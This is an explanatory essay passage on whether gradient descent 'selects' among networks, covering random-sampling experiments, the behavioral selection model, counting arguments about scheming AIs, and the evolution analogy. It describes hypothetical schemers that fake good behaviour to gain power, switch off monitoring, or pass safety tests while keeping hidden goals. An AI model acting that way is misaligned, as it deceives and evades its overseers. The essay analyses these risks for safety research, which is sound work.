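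Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on the starting weights. They produced 2,000 copies of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, by training and another 2,000 by guessing, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the trained networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed ones 82.8%. With a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, the trained networks averaged 96.3%, while the guessed networks did no better than before.

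The reason is similar to the one in the two-weight example. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten makes the outputs ten times as large but doesn't change which label gets the highest output. Guess and check uses only the labels, so the scale of the weights doesn't affect it, but gradient descent depends on the slopes. Large starting weights lead to large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the labels are right. The slopes then become tiny too, and training almost stops when the network only just separates the two digits.

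So the starting point changed the result by nearly 13 percentage points, with the same images and architecture. Other features of the starting point made hardly any difference. Peleg and Hein also began training from guessed networks, drawn at the standard scale, that already classified all 16 images correctly. Training improved almost all of them, because the loss continues to fall after the last error is gone, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from scratch. Gradient descent therefore moved from a random pick among the networks that fit the images to a better one.

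When Peleg and Hein widened the networks by adding units to each layer, the trained networks did better on new images, while the guessed ones mostly did not. The chance of guessing a network that fit the training data stayed the same. They attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. When they added layers, the guessed networks got worse and the trained ones got worse or stayed level, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well when there is plenty of data.

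### What happens with more data

Sixteen training images can be fitted in many ways, so it's not surprising that the method of finding a fit matters. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 training images and compared the whole spread of results rather than the average accuracy. The networks had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They trained a million networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and recorded how each one labelled the same 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways.

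They then estimated how often each labelling would occur if someone drew networks at random and kept those that fitted the training data. This is a Bayesian calculation that excludes the networks that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Drawing random networks until some fitted would be infeasible with 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks that is exact for infinitely wide ones.

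The two spreads were very similar. The estimated random picks got 1.61% of the test images wrong on average, and the trained networks got 1.88% wrong. Both methods produced 913 of the same labellings, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random picks. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, while typical labellings were many orders of magnitude rarer. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other architectures, with clothing images and film reviews, and with several variants of gradient descent. They concluded that the architecture's bias towards simple functions is the main reason trained networks do well on new data, and that gradient descent matters less.

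This is the best evidence for treating training as a random pick, but it has two limits. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others and that errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a whole labelling can therefore be approximated from 100 error probabilities, one per image. If two methods tend to misclassify the same few images, the same labellings will be common under both, even if their networks differ in other ways.

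The comparison also averages over starting points. Mingard and colleagues describe SGD's probability of finding a function as the size of its "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which training leads to that function. A million training runs could match a random pick as a group while the result of each run, including the single run a developer uses to train a large model, depended on its own starting point.

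Step size may also have an effect. The tangent-space picture, in which features stay fixed, approximates gradient descent by assuming infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. About a third of the probability under ordinary SGD went to labellings that never appeared in ten million samples from this approximation. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps caused this difference.

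Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied training set sizes between 16 images and many thousands. They wanted to explain why Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for gradient descent, while Yang and colleagues, who used much more data, found that typical random fits often did as well as trained networks or better.

The networks' weights could only be +1 or −1, which made it possible to count the networks. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which allows 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ different networks. A program took a random walk through these networks, flipping a few weights at a time. It recorded how often it had visited each combination of training and test accuracy, and it became less and less likely to return to the common ones. The record gradually became an estimate of how many networks had each combination. For the widest network, this took up to 645 hours.

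The table gives the accuracy of the smallest network on new images, first for the most common kind of random fit and then for networks trained by gradient descent on all the data at once. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Training images | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
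|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to about 13 on digits, and from 27 to 9 on clothing. In most comparisons it shrank as the data grew, but for a deeper network on digits it rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead by between 5 and 14 points with all three architectures on both collections.

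The trend is less clear if we count errors. On digits, a random fit from the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors as a trained network with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So whether the two methods are converging depends partly on the measure and the task.

Pakman and colleagues attribute their result to how many constraints the data impose. With little data, many networks fit, they vary widely, and gradient descent reaches unusually good ones. More data rules out more networks, and the remaining ones behave more alike, so it matters less how we choose among them. The two-weight network is an extreme case, because a single example fixes its output for every input. The balanced and lopsided networks both computed 2x, so the path training took could affect only their weights.

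### Why a random pick can do well

Random picks do surprisingly well for something so crude, and theorists have an explanation. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that chooses uniformly at random among all the parameter lists that fit the data. They prove that if a smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, can also explain the data, then the error of a random pick from networks with W units in each of D layers shrinks roughly in proportion to

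wdWD / n

where n is the number of training examples. If the large network has 10 layers of 100 units and the small one has 3 layers of 5, this is 15,000/n. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large, 150,000 examples would bring the error down to about 10%.

The proof works because a large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways. Its spare units can take many values without affecting the output, for example if the weights leading out of them are close to zero. Complicated functions that fit the data need most of the units to be set precisely, so they take up much less of weight space. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some corrupted labels.

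They say that nobody could run this learner in practice. Their result shows that a network can do well on new data without gradient descent, but not that gradient descent picks networks in the same way.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed on that point. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of the region of parameter space around a trained network where networks behave as it does. The region was smaller for networks they had trained to do badly on new data, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They call their results broadly consistent with the hypothesis but say that confirming any specific version needs more research. They also suggest testing it more directly by measuring the set of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. That would give the probability that training produces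 the behaviour, whereas the size of the final region gives only the probability of finding it by picking parameters at random.

A network may not be able to reach every region that fits the data. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the later stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through rock. They find that, with reasonable training settings, the parameters settle into a version of the Bayesian distribution that reflects which places the network can reach from where it is. If they are right, SGD is like a random pick within a neighbourhood determined by the earlier part of the run. That could explain why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement while Peleg and Hein found that a badly scaled initialisation did lasting damage.

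### The order of training

The order of the examples doesn't affect a random pick. If a program discards every network that fails on one example and then every network that fails on another, the same networks survive whichever example comes first. Bayesian updating doesn't depend on order either. In the example of the careful, sloppy and malicious programmers, each training episode multiplies the odds by fixed factors, and the product is the same in any order.

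The order of gradient steps usually affects the final network. Suppose the one-weight network starts at w = 1 and takes one step on each of two examples, with a learning rate of 0.05. Both have input 2, but one is correctly labelled 6 and the other is mislabelled as 1. If the correct example comes first, the weight goes to 1.8 and then back to 1.28. If the mislabelled one comes first, the weight goes to 0.8 and then up to 1.68. The later example has more influence on the result.

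With many passes through the data and a small learning rate, this difference would fade, because the combined loss has a single low point at w = 1.75. It could persist when the loss has several low points, as x cos(0.15πx) does, because a few early steps can determine which one the network reaches. The revised lottery ticket experiments, which needed weights from slightly into training, suggest that early steps matter in real networks.

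Training order also matters when a network moves from one task to another. Buckman observed, for example, that learning a new skill can wreck an old one. If post-training only reweighted a fixed stock of personas, as in the strongest version of the persona account, then giving a model the same episodes in a different order should produce the same Assistant. A lasting difference would be evidence that training had done more than reweight them, but the evidence would be weak if the learning rate was large, because the most recent episodes would then have extra influence anyway.

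### Networks that evolution helped to train

One experiment divides training between picking and modifying. Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, point out that gradient descent follows a single path to a single solution, so it can't explore alternatives that might do better on new data. Evolving the parameters would be too slow because there are so many. Instead, they evolved activations, the numbers a network's layers produce when it processes an image.

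For each training image, their program kept a population of 240 candidate sets of activations. In each generation it chose the 20 candidates that led to the best predictions and made 220 new ones by averaging pairs and adding random noise. It ran for up to 300 generations at each chosen layer, starting from the first. Vegesna and Dahal then trained a network by gradient descent to produce the winning activations. The main body of the network never received gradients from the usual classification loss.

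The results came close to those of ordinary training with SGD. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the evolved targets led to 88.3% accuracy on new images, against 89.1% for SGD. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figures were 61.6% and 62.3%. When the experimenters also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the best version of their method was 1.0 percentage point behind SGD on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points behind on CIFAR-100.

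The networks were quite different internally. Vegesna and Dahal compared activations using cosine distance, which is 0 for identical patterns and 2 for opposite ones. The activations of SGD-trained networks stayed at a distance of about 1 from the evolved targets, as unrelated patterns would. This figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order and still look unrelated. But the networks also differed on a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units, which is how similarly a network treats different images. In the first layers, the networks with evolved targets separated the categories more sharply.

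The two routes led to nearly the same accuracy but different internal workings. For a developer who cares only about accuracy on similar images, the choice of route made a difference of a point or two. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know how the network reached its answers or how it would respond to further training. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from evolution, because the evolved targets began as the activations of an untrained network, and learning to match them required extra layers.

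### Evolution strategies for language models

In the experiment with evolved activations, the networks still learned by gradient descent. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, post-trained language models without it. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a model, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model towards the copies that scored well. Qiu and colleagues did this with all the parameters of models that have billions of them. Most people had thought the method couldn't work at that size, and they present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

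With billions of parameters, a random direction almost never lines up with the gradient. But as in the digit-recognition experiment by Kucharavy and colleagues, a copy only needs a change that helps, and pre-training may have left the model at a point where many small changes do. Other researchers have reported that an even simpler method works on current large models. They add random noise to a pre-trained model many times, keep the copies that score best and combine their answers by vote. This was competitive with reinforcement learning and evolution strategies.

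The voting method does pick from many. The copies never change once made, so the improvement comes entirely from which ones the program keeps. But every copy is a slight variation on one pre-trained model, which gradient descent built. Adding the same amount of noise to a network with random parameters would produce more networks that couldn't write a sentence. The quality of the pool depends on the starting network, as it did for the offspring of the lopsided network.

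An evolution strategy is closer to gradient descent than to the voting method. It discards all the copies at the end of each round and continues with one altered model. When the noise is small, the average step follows the gradient, as in the limit results for mutation and selection. It would therefore move the balanced and lopsided networks by the same amounts as gradient descent does, and those two amounts are very different.

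### From small networks to large ones

Most of the experiments comparing training with random picking involve small networks and simple tasks. LeNet learned from 16 images, the networks with weights of +1 and −1 learned from at most 600, and the largest network in the main experiment by Mingard and colleagues had about two million parameters. Pakman and colleagues say they were trying to isolate effects that are hard to see in large-scale training, not to model it.

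Besides being smaller than language models, the networks in these experiments fit their training data perfectly. A language model can't fit its pre-training text perfectly, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. We would therefore have to define the pool of networks to pick from by some level of loss, and the comparison could depend on the level we chose. Post-training also starts from a trained model, so its natural pool is the set of networks near that model, not all networks that do well on the post-training data.

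If random picks and trained networks keep becoming more alike as the data grows, then whether a network is trained or picked at random plausibly makes little difference to how a model with trillions of words of data handles ordinary text, where the data leaves little room for low-loss networks to disagree. But disagreement about a particular behaviour depends on how much of the data bears on that behaviour, and even a huge training set may contain very few examples of an unusual situation. For such behaviour a large model could be in the same position as LeNet with its 16 images, and the starting point could again matter a great deal.

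This reasoning extrapolates from small networks, and it could be wrong in either direction. Large networks may have a stronger bias towards simple functions, which would make low-loss networks agree even where there is little data. The width experiments suggest the opposite, since widening a network helped trained networks more than guessed ones. Predicting a model's character by counting the low-loss networks of each kind relies on the assumption that it makes little difference whether a network was trained or guessed. The evidence for that assumption is strongest for behaviour that plenty of data covers.

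Testing how the training route affects a large model takes less compute than testing the volume hypothesis, because developers don't need to sample random networks. They could post-train several copies of one pre-trained model on the same examples in different orders, or post-train models from different pre-training runs, until all of them had the same loss. Then they could compare the models' answers to questions unlike anything in the examples.

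## What does "training selects for" get right and wrong?

Developers mostly want to know how a model will behave in situations that its training didn't cover, and two models with the same loss can differ there. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, who work on AI safety, have the most developed account of this behaviour in terms of selection. Their behavioral selection model starts from the idea that we should expect an AI to have cognitive patterns that were selected because of the behaviour they produced in training. A cognitive pattern can be anything inside the model that drives its choices, such as a habit of flattering users, a wish for high scores or a long-term plan.

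### Motives that bring about their own selection

Mallen and Shlegeris present this as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A pattern leads to actions, which have consequences. For example, if a model writes code that passes its tests, it earns a high reward, which makes the training program strengthen the patterns that produced the code. Those patterns then have more influence on the model in deployment, when people use it for real work. To predict a model's motives, we ask which patterns gain the most influence in deployment through the actions they cause in training.

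Several kinds of motive can do this equally well:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something slightly earlier in the chain, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want almost anything else in the long run, and seek influence in deployment because it would give them the power to get it.
- *Kludges* are bundles of narrower wants that happen to score well in training, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting users to feel pleased.

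Any of these motives would lead a model to cheat on a coding test if it could do so by writing a program that just prints the expected answers. In deployment, they would lead to different behavior. A schemer might switch off the software that monitors it when it thought it could get away with that, while a model with a kludge of motives that training had tuned to coding tests would have no reason to.

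Since these motives produce the same behaviour in training, the behaviour can't tell us which one the model has. To judge that, we need a prior, meaning how likely training is to produce each motive apart from its effect on reward. A motive may be more likely because it is simple, or because pre-training already built something like it. If we thought before seeing any training that a kludge was 85% likely, a fitness-seeker 10% and a schemer 5%, and all three would earn the same reward, we should keep those probabilities afterwards. So unless one kind of motive earns more reward than the others, our answer to the question that worries people most, whether a model is a schemer, depends entirely on the prior.

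Mallen later conceded that the model leaves out some important things. The biggest is reflection, since an AI might think about what it wants and revise its aims. Mallen says this could be the dominant cause of AI motives. The model also leaves out many of the specific ways a motive might arise, and it doesn't cover what happens after deployment, when AIs that can remember and talk to one another may develop motives through something like culture. He still considers it quite predictive for the short and medium term.

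Omitting reflection and omitting concrete paths both leave out how an AI's motives change. An AI can reason its way to a new aim without anything choosing that aim from a set, and training can build a motive out of something else, a history that a comparison of finished motives misses.

### Were there alternatives to select from?

The objection to the word "selects" has four steps:

1. Selection picks among alternatives that already exist.
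2. Gradient descent has one network, and alters it.
3. So training never had a collection of finished networks with different motives to choose from.
4. People who say that training selects for a motive often reason as if it had.

Arthur's diner selects a dish from a menu although the kitchen hasn't cooked any of them, so one could argue that the alternatives only have to be possible. But by that standard, a ball that rolls into a valley has selected that valley from all the others in the landscape. We can talk this way, but the ball's starting point and the slope beneath it explain where it is, and the other valleys add nothing to that explanation.

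Gradient descent alters a single network, but a network can hold several patterns at once, and Mallen and Shlegeris are talking about those patterns. Late in grokking, for example, a memorizing circuit competed with a general one. The objection that there is only one network therefore doesn't apply to a motive that is already present. A pre-trained model sometimes flatters people because people flatter each other, and if raters reward flattery, the flattering answers become more common. "Training selects for flattery" is a fair summary of that. But a secret plan to win the developers' trust and use it later may not exist anywhere in the network when post-training begins. Saying that training selects for such a plan leaves out the stage at which training would have to build it.

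In reinforcement learning, the reward can also reinforce only what the network has tried. Suppose a video game has a bug that gives an enormous reward to any player who makes twelve particular moves in a row, and an untrained network makes each of those moves one time in ten. The sequence will come up about once in a trillion games, so the chance that it occurs at all in a billion training games is about one in a thousand. Exploiting the bug would earn more reward than any other strategy, but training will almost certainly miss it unless rewards for other moves happen to make these moves more likely.

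The phrase "training selects for X" makes it easy to reason as if training had a set of finished networks to choose from. It can mean that a network with X would score well, or that training will probably produce a network with X. Some people who use the phrase have explained that they mean only the first. But the worrying conclusions about AI need the second, which doesn't follow from the first. Carlsmith, in a 2023 report discussed below, gives the example of wheels, which seem to have been hard for evolution to produce, although he adds that they may not be much use in most natural environments.

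A defender can reply that "select" is shorthand for "reinforce", and that everyone who trains networks knows this. The substitution works for "training selects for flattery", since "training reinforces flattery" is still true. But changing "training selects for schemers" to "training reinforces scheming" raises a question that the original wording obscures, which is when the scheming started.

The shorthand also obscures the fact that a pattern's gain depends on more than its behaviour. Two motives that lead to the same action can receive very different updates, as the balanced and lopsided networks did, because the slopes depend on the weights that carry each motive. A theory based only on the consequences of behaviour has to account for these differences in the prior.

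Some researchers drop the vocabulary of selection and reward altogether because they see reward as a tool for adjusting networks, not something that networks want. That seems unnecessary, since "reinforce" and "alter" describe what happens, and "select" is accurate where the patterns already exist.

### Counting the possible goals

The idea of choosing among finished minds matters most in counting arguments about hidden goals. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced AIs will perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such AIs schemers, and he uses "episode" for the period over which training actively pushes a model to do well.

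Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each episode. A model that isn't a schemer has to want something fairly specific to score well, such as gold coins in this episode, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness, because any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until its developers trust it. So more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well. According to the strict counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

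Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this version. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, he notes, but factories still build cars. In his illustration, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each training step can rule out half of the remaining goals, so a hundred steps would overcome the odds. Large training runs have far more steps than that. He relies instead on a hazy counting argument, in which the many ways a model could become a schemer are a reason to take scheming seriously until somebody explains why training would avoid it. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans, if developers train it with standard methods on varied, realistic, long tasks.

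The best-known criticism is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 post by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on the AI Optimists blog. It applies the same reasoning to ordinary learning. In one experiment, a network was trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ functions fit the examples perfectly. Nearly all of them give nonsense for the other pairs. If training drew a function at random from this set, the network would almost certainly have failed to generalize, but it learned to add.

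Belrose and Pope also point out that networks that fail on new data lie close to the good ones. Researchers deliberately found networks that sorted nearly all the training examples correctly but got under 53% of new ones right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training started in the same region and ended at a network that got 98.5% right. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

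They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. But we can divide up the outcomes in different ways. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a chord (a straight line across the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

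- If we pick two random points on the circle and join them, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, it is 1/2.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, it is 1/4.

Each method is "random", so the question has no answer until we say which one we used. Similarly, "most possible goals are bad" doesn't give the probability of a bad goal until we say how training arrives at a goal.

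Belrose and Pope also object that there may be no definite goals to count. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of these the frog was after, and that natural selection couldn't settle it. Belrose and Pope think that "goal" is just a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so a long list of goals that all fit a frog's behaviour is a list of descriptions of one frog. This seems right for goals that never lead to different behaviour, but goals that fit the same behaviour in training can lead to different behaviour later. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a network learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the network still went right. "Get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in training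 and different behaviour afterwards, whichever we call the network's real goal.

### Counting parameter settings instead

Evan Hubinger, whose work Carlsmith cites as a source of the counting argument, agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said that his own version counts parameter settings. Simple functions take up much more of parameter space, so counting parameter settings predicts that networks will generalize, and the comparison with addition no longer refutes his argument.

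One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay says that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. Suppose that ten bits (ones and zeros) determine a network's goal, and that helpfulness requires particular values for eight of them. The other two can be anything, so 4 of the 1,024 possible strings give a helpful network. If an instruction to pursue whatever goal the remaining bits spell out takes only three bits, the other seven are free, and 128 strings contain that instruction. Strings for arbitrary goals then outnumber strings for helpfulness by 32 to 1, although each arbitrary goal has only one string and helpfulness has four.

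The result depends on the code. If pre-training had already given the network a concept of helpfulness, and five bits were enough to point to it, 32 strings would be helpful and the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. Carlsmith similarly argues that a schemer needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values just as a non-schemer does, so it is simpler only to the extent that its goal concept is easier to point to. He also thinks that schemers need extra reasoning, because they have to work out that they should play along and keep checking for a chance to stop. He guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the gain in simplicity.

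Another commenter asks what counting adds once we weight everything by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Data can narrow a large space of possibilities to a small region. In the video game, the network learned to go to the coin when the coin's position varied in just a couple of percent of the training episodes. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes, but the network didn't learn any of them.

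Some defenders of counting arguments reply that the way we count hardly matters. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* says that almost any way of drawing a powerful AI at random would rarely produce friendly goals, unless we built friendliness into the method. The author answers that only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible DNA sequences for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. We would still be wrong to expect clever animals without legs, because natural selection produces legs again and again. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces friendliness as reliably. The author accepts that counting is some evidence, and the commenter accepts that the main task is to find out how training changes the starting odds.

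So counting supports a much weaker conclusion than either a 25% chance or a 0.1% chance. Weighted counts also treat a trained network as a draw from a pool, and the random-sampling experiments support this least where training data is scarce. Data is scarce on whether a model would seize power if it had a safe opportunity, because developers can't easily include such opportunities in training.

### Can small steps reach a hidden goal?

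If training modifies one network, it is better to start from the goals the network already has and consider where small changes could take them. Carlsmith does this as well. He distinguishes between a long-term goal that arises for reasons unrelated to scheming and then motivates it, and one that gradient descent creates because it would lead to scheming and so to higher reward.

In his example of a goal that training would have to create, a model starts with the goal of satisfying its curiosity during the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. If its goal were instead to satisfy its curiosity over all time, and it understood that it was in training, it might behave perfectly now so that it could pursue that goal freely later. That would raise its reward. But gradient descent responds only to the effect of tiny changes, and extending the goal's time horizon slightly might not raise reward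 at all.

The claim "models with long horizons score better, so training lengthens horizons" can be true of selection in a population but false of gradient descent on a single network. Suppose a model cares about the next h days. If h is below 30, it earns an average reward of 0.9. If h is 30 or more, it expects good behaviour to benefit it after deployment, and it earns 1.0. When h is 1, the slope of the reward with respect to h is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change h. In a population of models with horizons from 1 to 60 days, those with horizons of at least 30 days would spread, and the average horizon would rise.

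The barrier disappears if the benefit arrives gradually. If every extra day raised the reward by 0.002, gradient descent could follow the slope all the way up. Carlsmith doubts that the benefit usually arrives this gradually, and asks us to imagine tweaking the connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change would make him care chiefly about the distant future. But Carlsmith also warns that we have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach, especially with so many parameters to adjust; people once thought that evolution couldn't produce eyes.

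How much training has to change to give a model a new goal also depends on the model's structure. If the goal sits in a sort of slot, separate from the machinery that pursues it, changing the slot's contents redirects everything at once. If the model's goals are a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, training would have to change much more of it. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere in between, and compares two workers on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work, while Bob hates cruelty to animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. Bob is as strong and smart as Fred but will probably do the job worse, because his compassion gets in the way. If schemers are like Bob, they will score worse than models that like the task. The behavioral selection model's assumption that the motives are equally fit would then be wrong, and schemers would be less likely than it predicts.

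Scheming could arise more easily if a model already had, among many other drives, a weak long-term one that produced a little scheming. Gradient descent could then strengthen that drive step by step, since each step would raise the reward. "Selects for" describes this process fairly well because the drive existed beforehand. But an explanation of why the model schemes would have to begin with how it got the weak drive.

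Counting still plays a part in the argument, though a more modest one, because if many goals would lead to scheming, one of them may be close to where the model already is. Carlsmith compares this to a man with ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of his house, whose nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. He adds in a footnote that the inference is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. Schemer goals may well be clustered like that, since each would need the same change from short-term to long-term concern, in which case a hundred of them would be no easier to reach than one.

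Non-schemers' goals also have an advantage, because training pushes towards them from the start. For example, a model that learned to collect round gold objects, because most of them were coins, needs only a small change to collect gold coins instead. Carlsmith considers the outcome uncertain. He also thinks scheming is more likely if the path training takes affects the result, because a direct comparison of finished models would probably favour non-schemers, which reason less. He thinks the most likely way to get a schemer is for training to reach a schemer's goal early and then be unable to move away from it. So even if training doesn't choose among finished models, hidden goals aren't necessarily less likely.

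### Which conclusions still hold

The table sorts some common inferences by whether they hold for one network that gradient descent modifies.

| Inference | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training pushes directly only on what affects the computed loss | Holds | If changing a parameter makes no difference to the loss, its slope is zero |
| The loss can't separate two motives that produce the same outputs on all the training data | Holds | Their losses are equal, though the updates to them may differ |
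| A behaviour that the model already shows, and that scores above average, will become more common | Usually holds | The step makes it more likely, but changes to shared parameters can interfere |
| A network with X would score best, so training will produce X | Needs evidence | X has to be within reach of small steps |
| Most low-loss networks have X, so this one probably does | Needs evidence | The training process has to resemble a random draw with respect to X |
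| All low-loss networks are equally reachable | Fails | Where training starts affects where it ends |
| Training against a bad goal removes it | Needs evidence | Training may alter it or leave it in place for other situations |

As a rule, training pushes only on what affects the loss, but parameters that serve one behaviour often serve others, so a push on the first can accidentally change the rest. Weight decay also shrinks parameters whether or not they affect the answers, though the rule still applies if we count its penalty as part of the loss. Carlsmith describes a possible consequence for schemers. Once a model is behaving well for the sake of some later goal, it would behave just as well for the sake of a different one. The loss then no longer keeps the goal fixed, so side effects of training could change it, even if the model was behaving well to protect it.

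The assumption that training removes a bad goal comes most directly from the selection picture. If developers had a hundred models and discarded the ones that wanted round gold objects, that want would be gone from the collection. But when they train a single model that wants round gold objects, the reward falls each time it picks up a gold button, and the gradient step changes whatever parameters contributed to picking it up. The model might come to want coins, or it might keep wanting round gold objects and learn an exception for buttons, in which case it would go after a gold ring the first time it saw one. The reward would be the same in both cases until a ring appeared.

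### When developers choose between models

Developers do sometimes select in the literal sense. They may train several networks from different random starting points, or with different settings, and keep the one that does best on a test. They also save copies of a network's parameters during training, called checkpoints, and can compare these and go back to an earlier one. Both practices meet the earlier criterion for selection, because comparing the candidates doesn't alter them.

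Separate training runs can produce models with real differences to select between. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues in which several copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. He also cites a 2018 account by Alex Irpan of reinforcement learning runs that succeeded or failed depending only on the random seed, the number that determines a run's chance events. Checkpoints from a single run usually differ less, because each comes from further training of the one before.

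Developers who pick a checkpoint and continue training from it are both selecting and modifying. They may also reuse a successful set of training data and settings for their next model, with a few changes. Because people copy, vary and sometimes drop these recipes, they are more like the things that evolve in biology than anything inside the training run is.

The behavioral selection model covers these choices as well, because a pattern has no influence in deployment if developers discard the model that contains it. "Selects for" describes this part of the process accurately, but these choices have a weak effect compared with gradient descent. Large models are expensive to train, so developers have few complete runs to choose between. If one run in a million would produce some valuable trait, the chance that any of 16 runs has it is about 0.0016%.

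The difference between choosing models and modifying them can affect how developers should use a safety test. Suppose they train 100 models, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a bad hidden goal. The test detects the goal in 15 of the 20 and misses it in 5. If the developers discard the 15, 85 models remain and 5 of them, or 5.9%, are bad. If they train the 15 until they pass, they still have 100 models, and the share that is bad depends on how the training worked. If all 15 became sound, the share would be 5%. If 14 became sound and one learned to pass the test while keeping its bad goal, the share would be 6%, which is worse than discarding the 15.

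## Does the evolution analogy for AI goals need a population?

Developers select when they discard a bad model, but they build each model by altering a single network. The best-known argument that AIs will end up with the wrong goals nevertheless starts from natural selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* reports the book's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods. The evolution analogy supports one step in the argument for that claim.

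### The argument, premise by premise

1. Natural selection among many varying individuals favoured whatever traits left more descendants. (Mentions a population.)
2. The people who resulted want other things, such as tasty food, sex and friendship. Once they could, they invented birth control and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. (No population.)
3. So a process that shapes a mind only through its outward results can produce a mind that wants something other than those results, and the difference may not show until circumstances change. (No population.)
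4. Gradient descent also shapes an AI through its outward results. (No population.)
5. So a trained AI may want things its makers did not intend. (No population.)

The population appears only in the description of how natural selection works. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also introduces the "many individuals with varying characteristics" there. Premise 3 would also follow if some other process had produced a single person who used birth control. Pointing out that training has no population would therefore defeat the argument only if the critic also showed that premise 3 fails for processes that modify one thing.

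People disagree about how much the analogy is supposed to prove. The philosopher Will MacAskill treats it as a main support for the book's claim that it is extremely hard to give an AI the goals we want. A defender of the book replies that the analogy only shows that the link between training and goals is complicated. On this view, the book's claim also depends on other premises, namely that some of the complications are hard to notice or fix, and that some appear only after an AI has reflected on its aims or after AIs have built other AIs. None of these premises refers to a population either.

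### The differences Yudkowsky and Soares accept

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that evolution and gradient descent differ. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they first contrast the data AIs learn from, human text and artificial exercises, with our ancestors' lives in bands of hunter-gatherers. They add that raising AIs in a simulated tribe wouldn't produce human values, since even evolution probably wouldn't produce them again if it started over from jellyfish.

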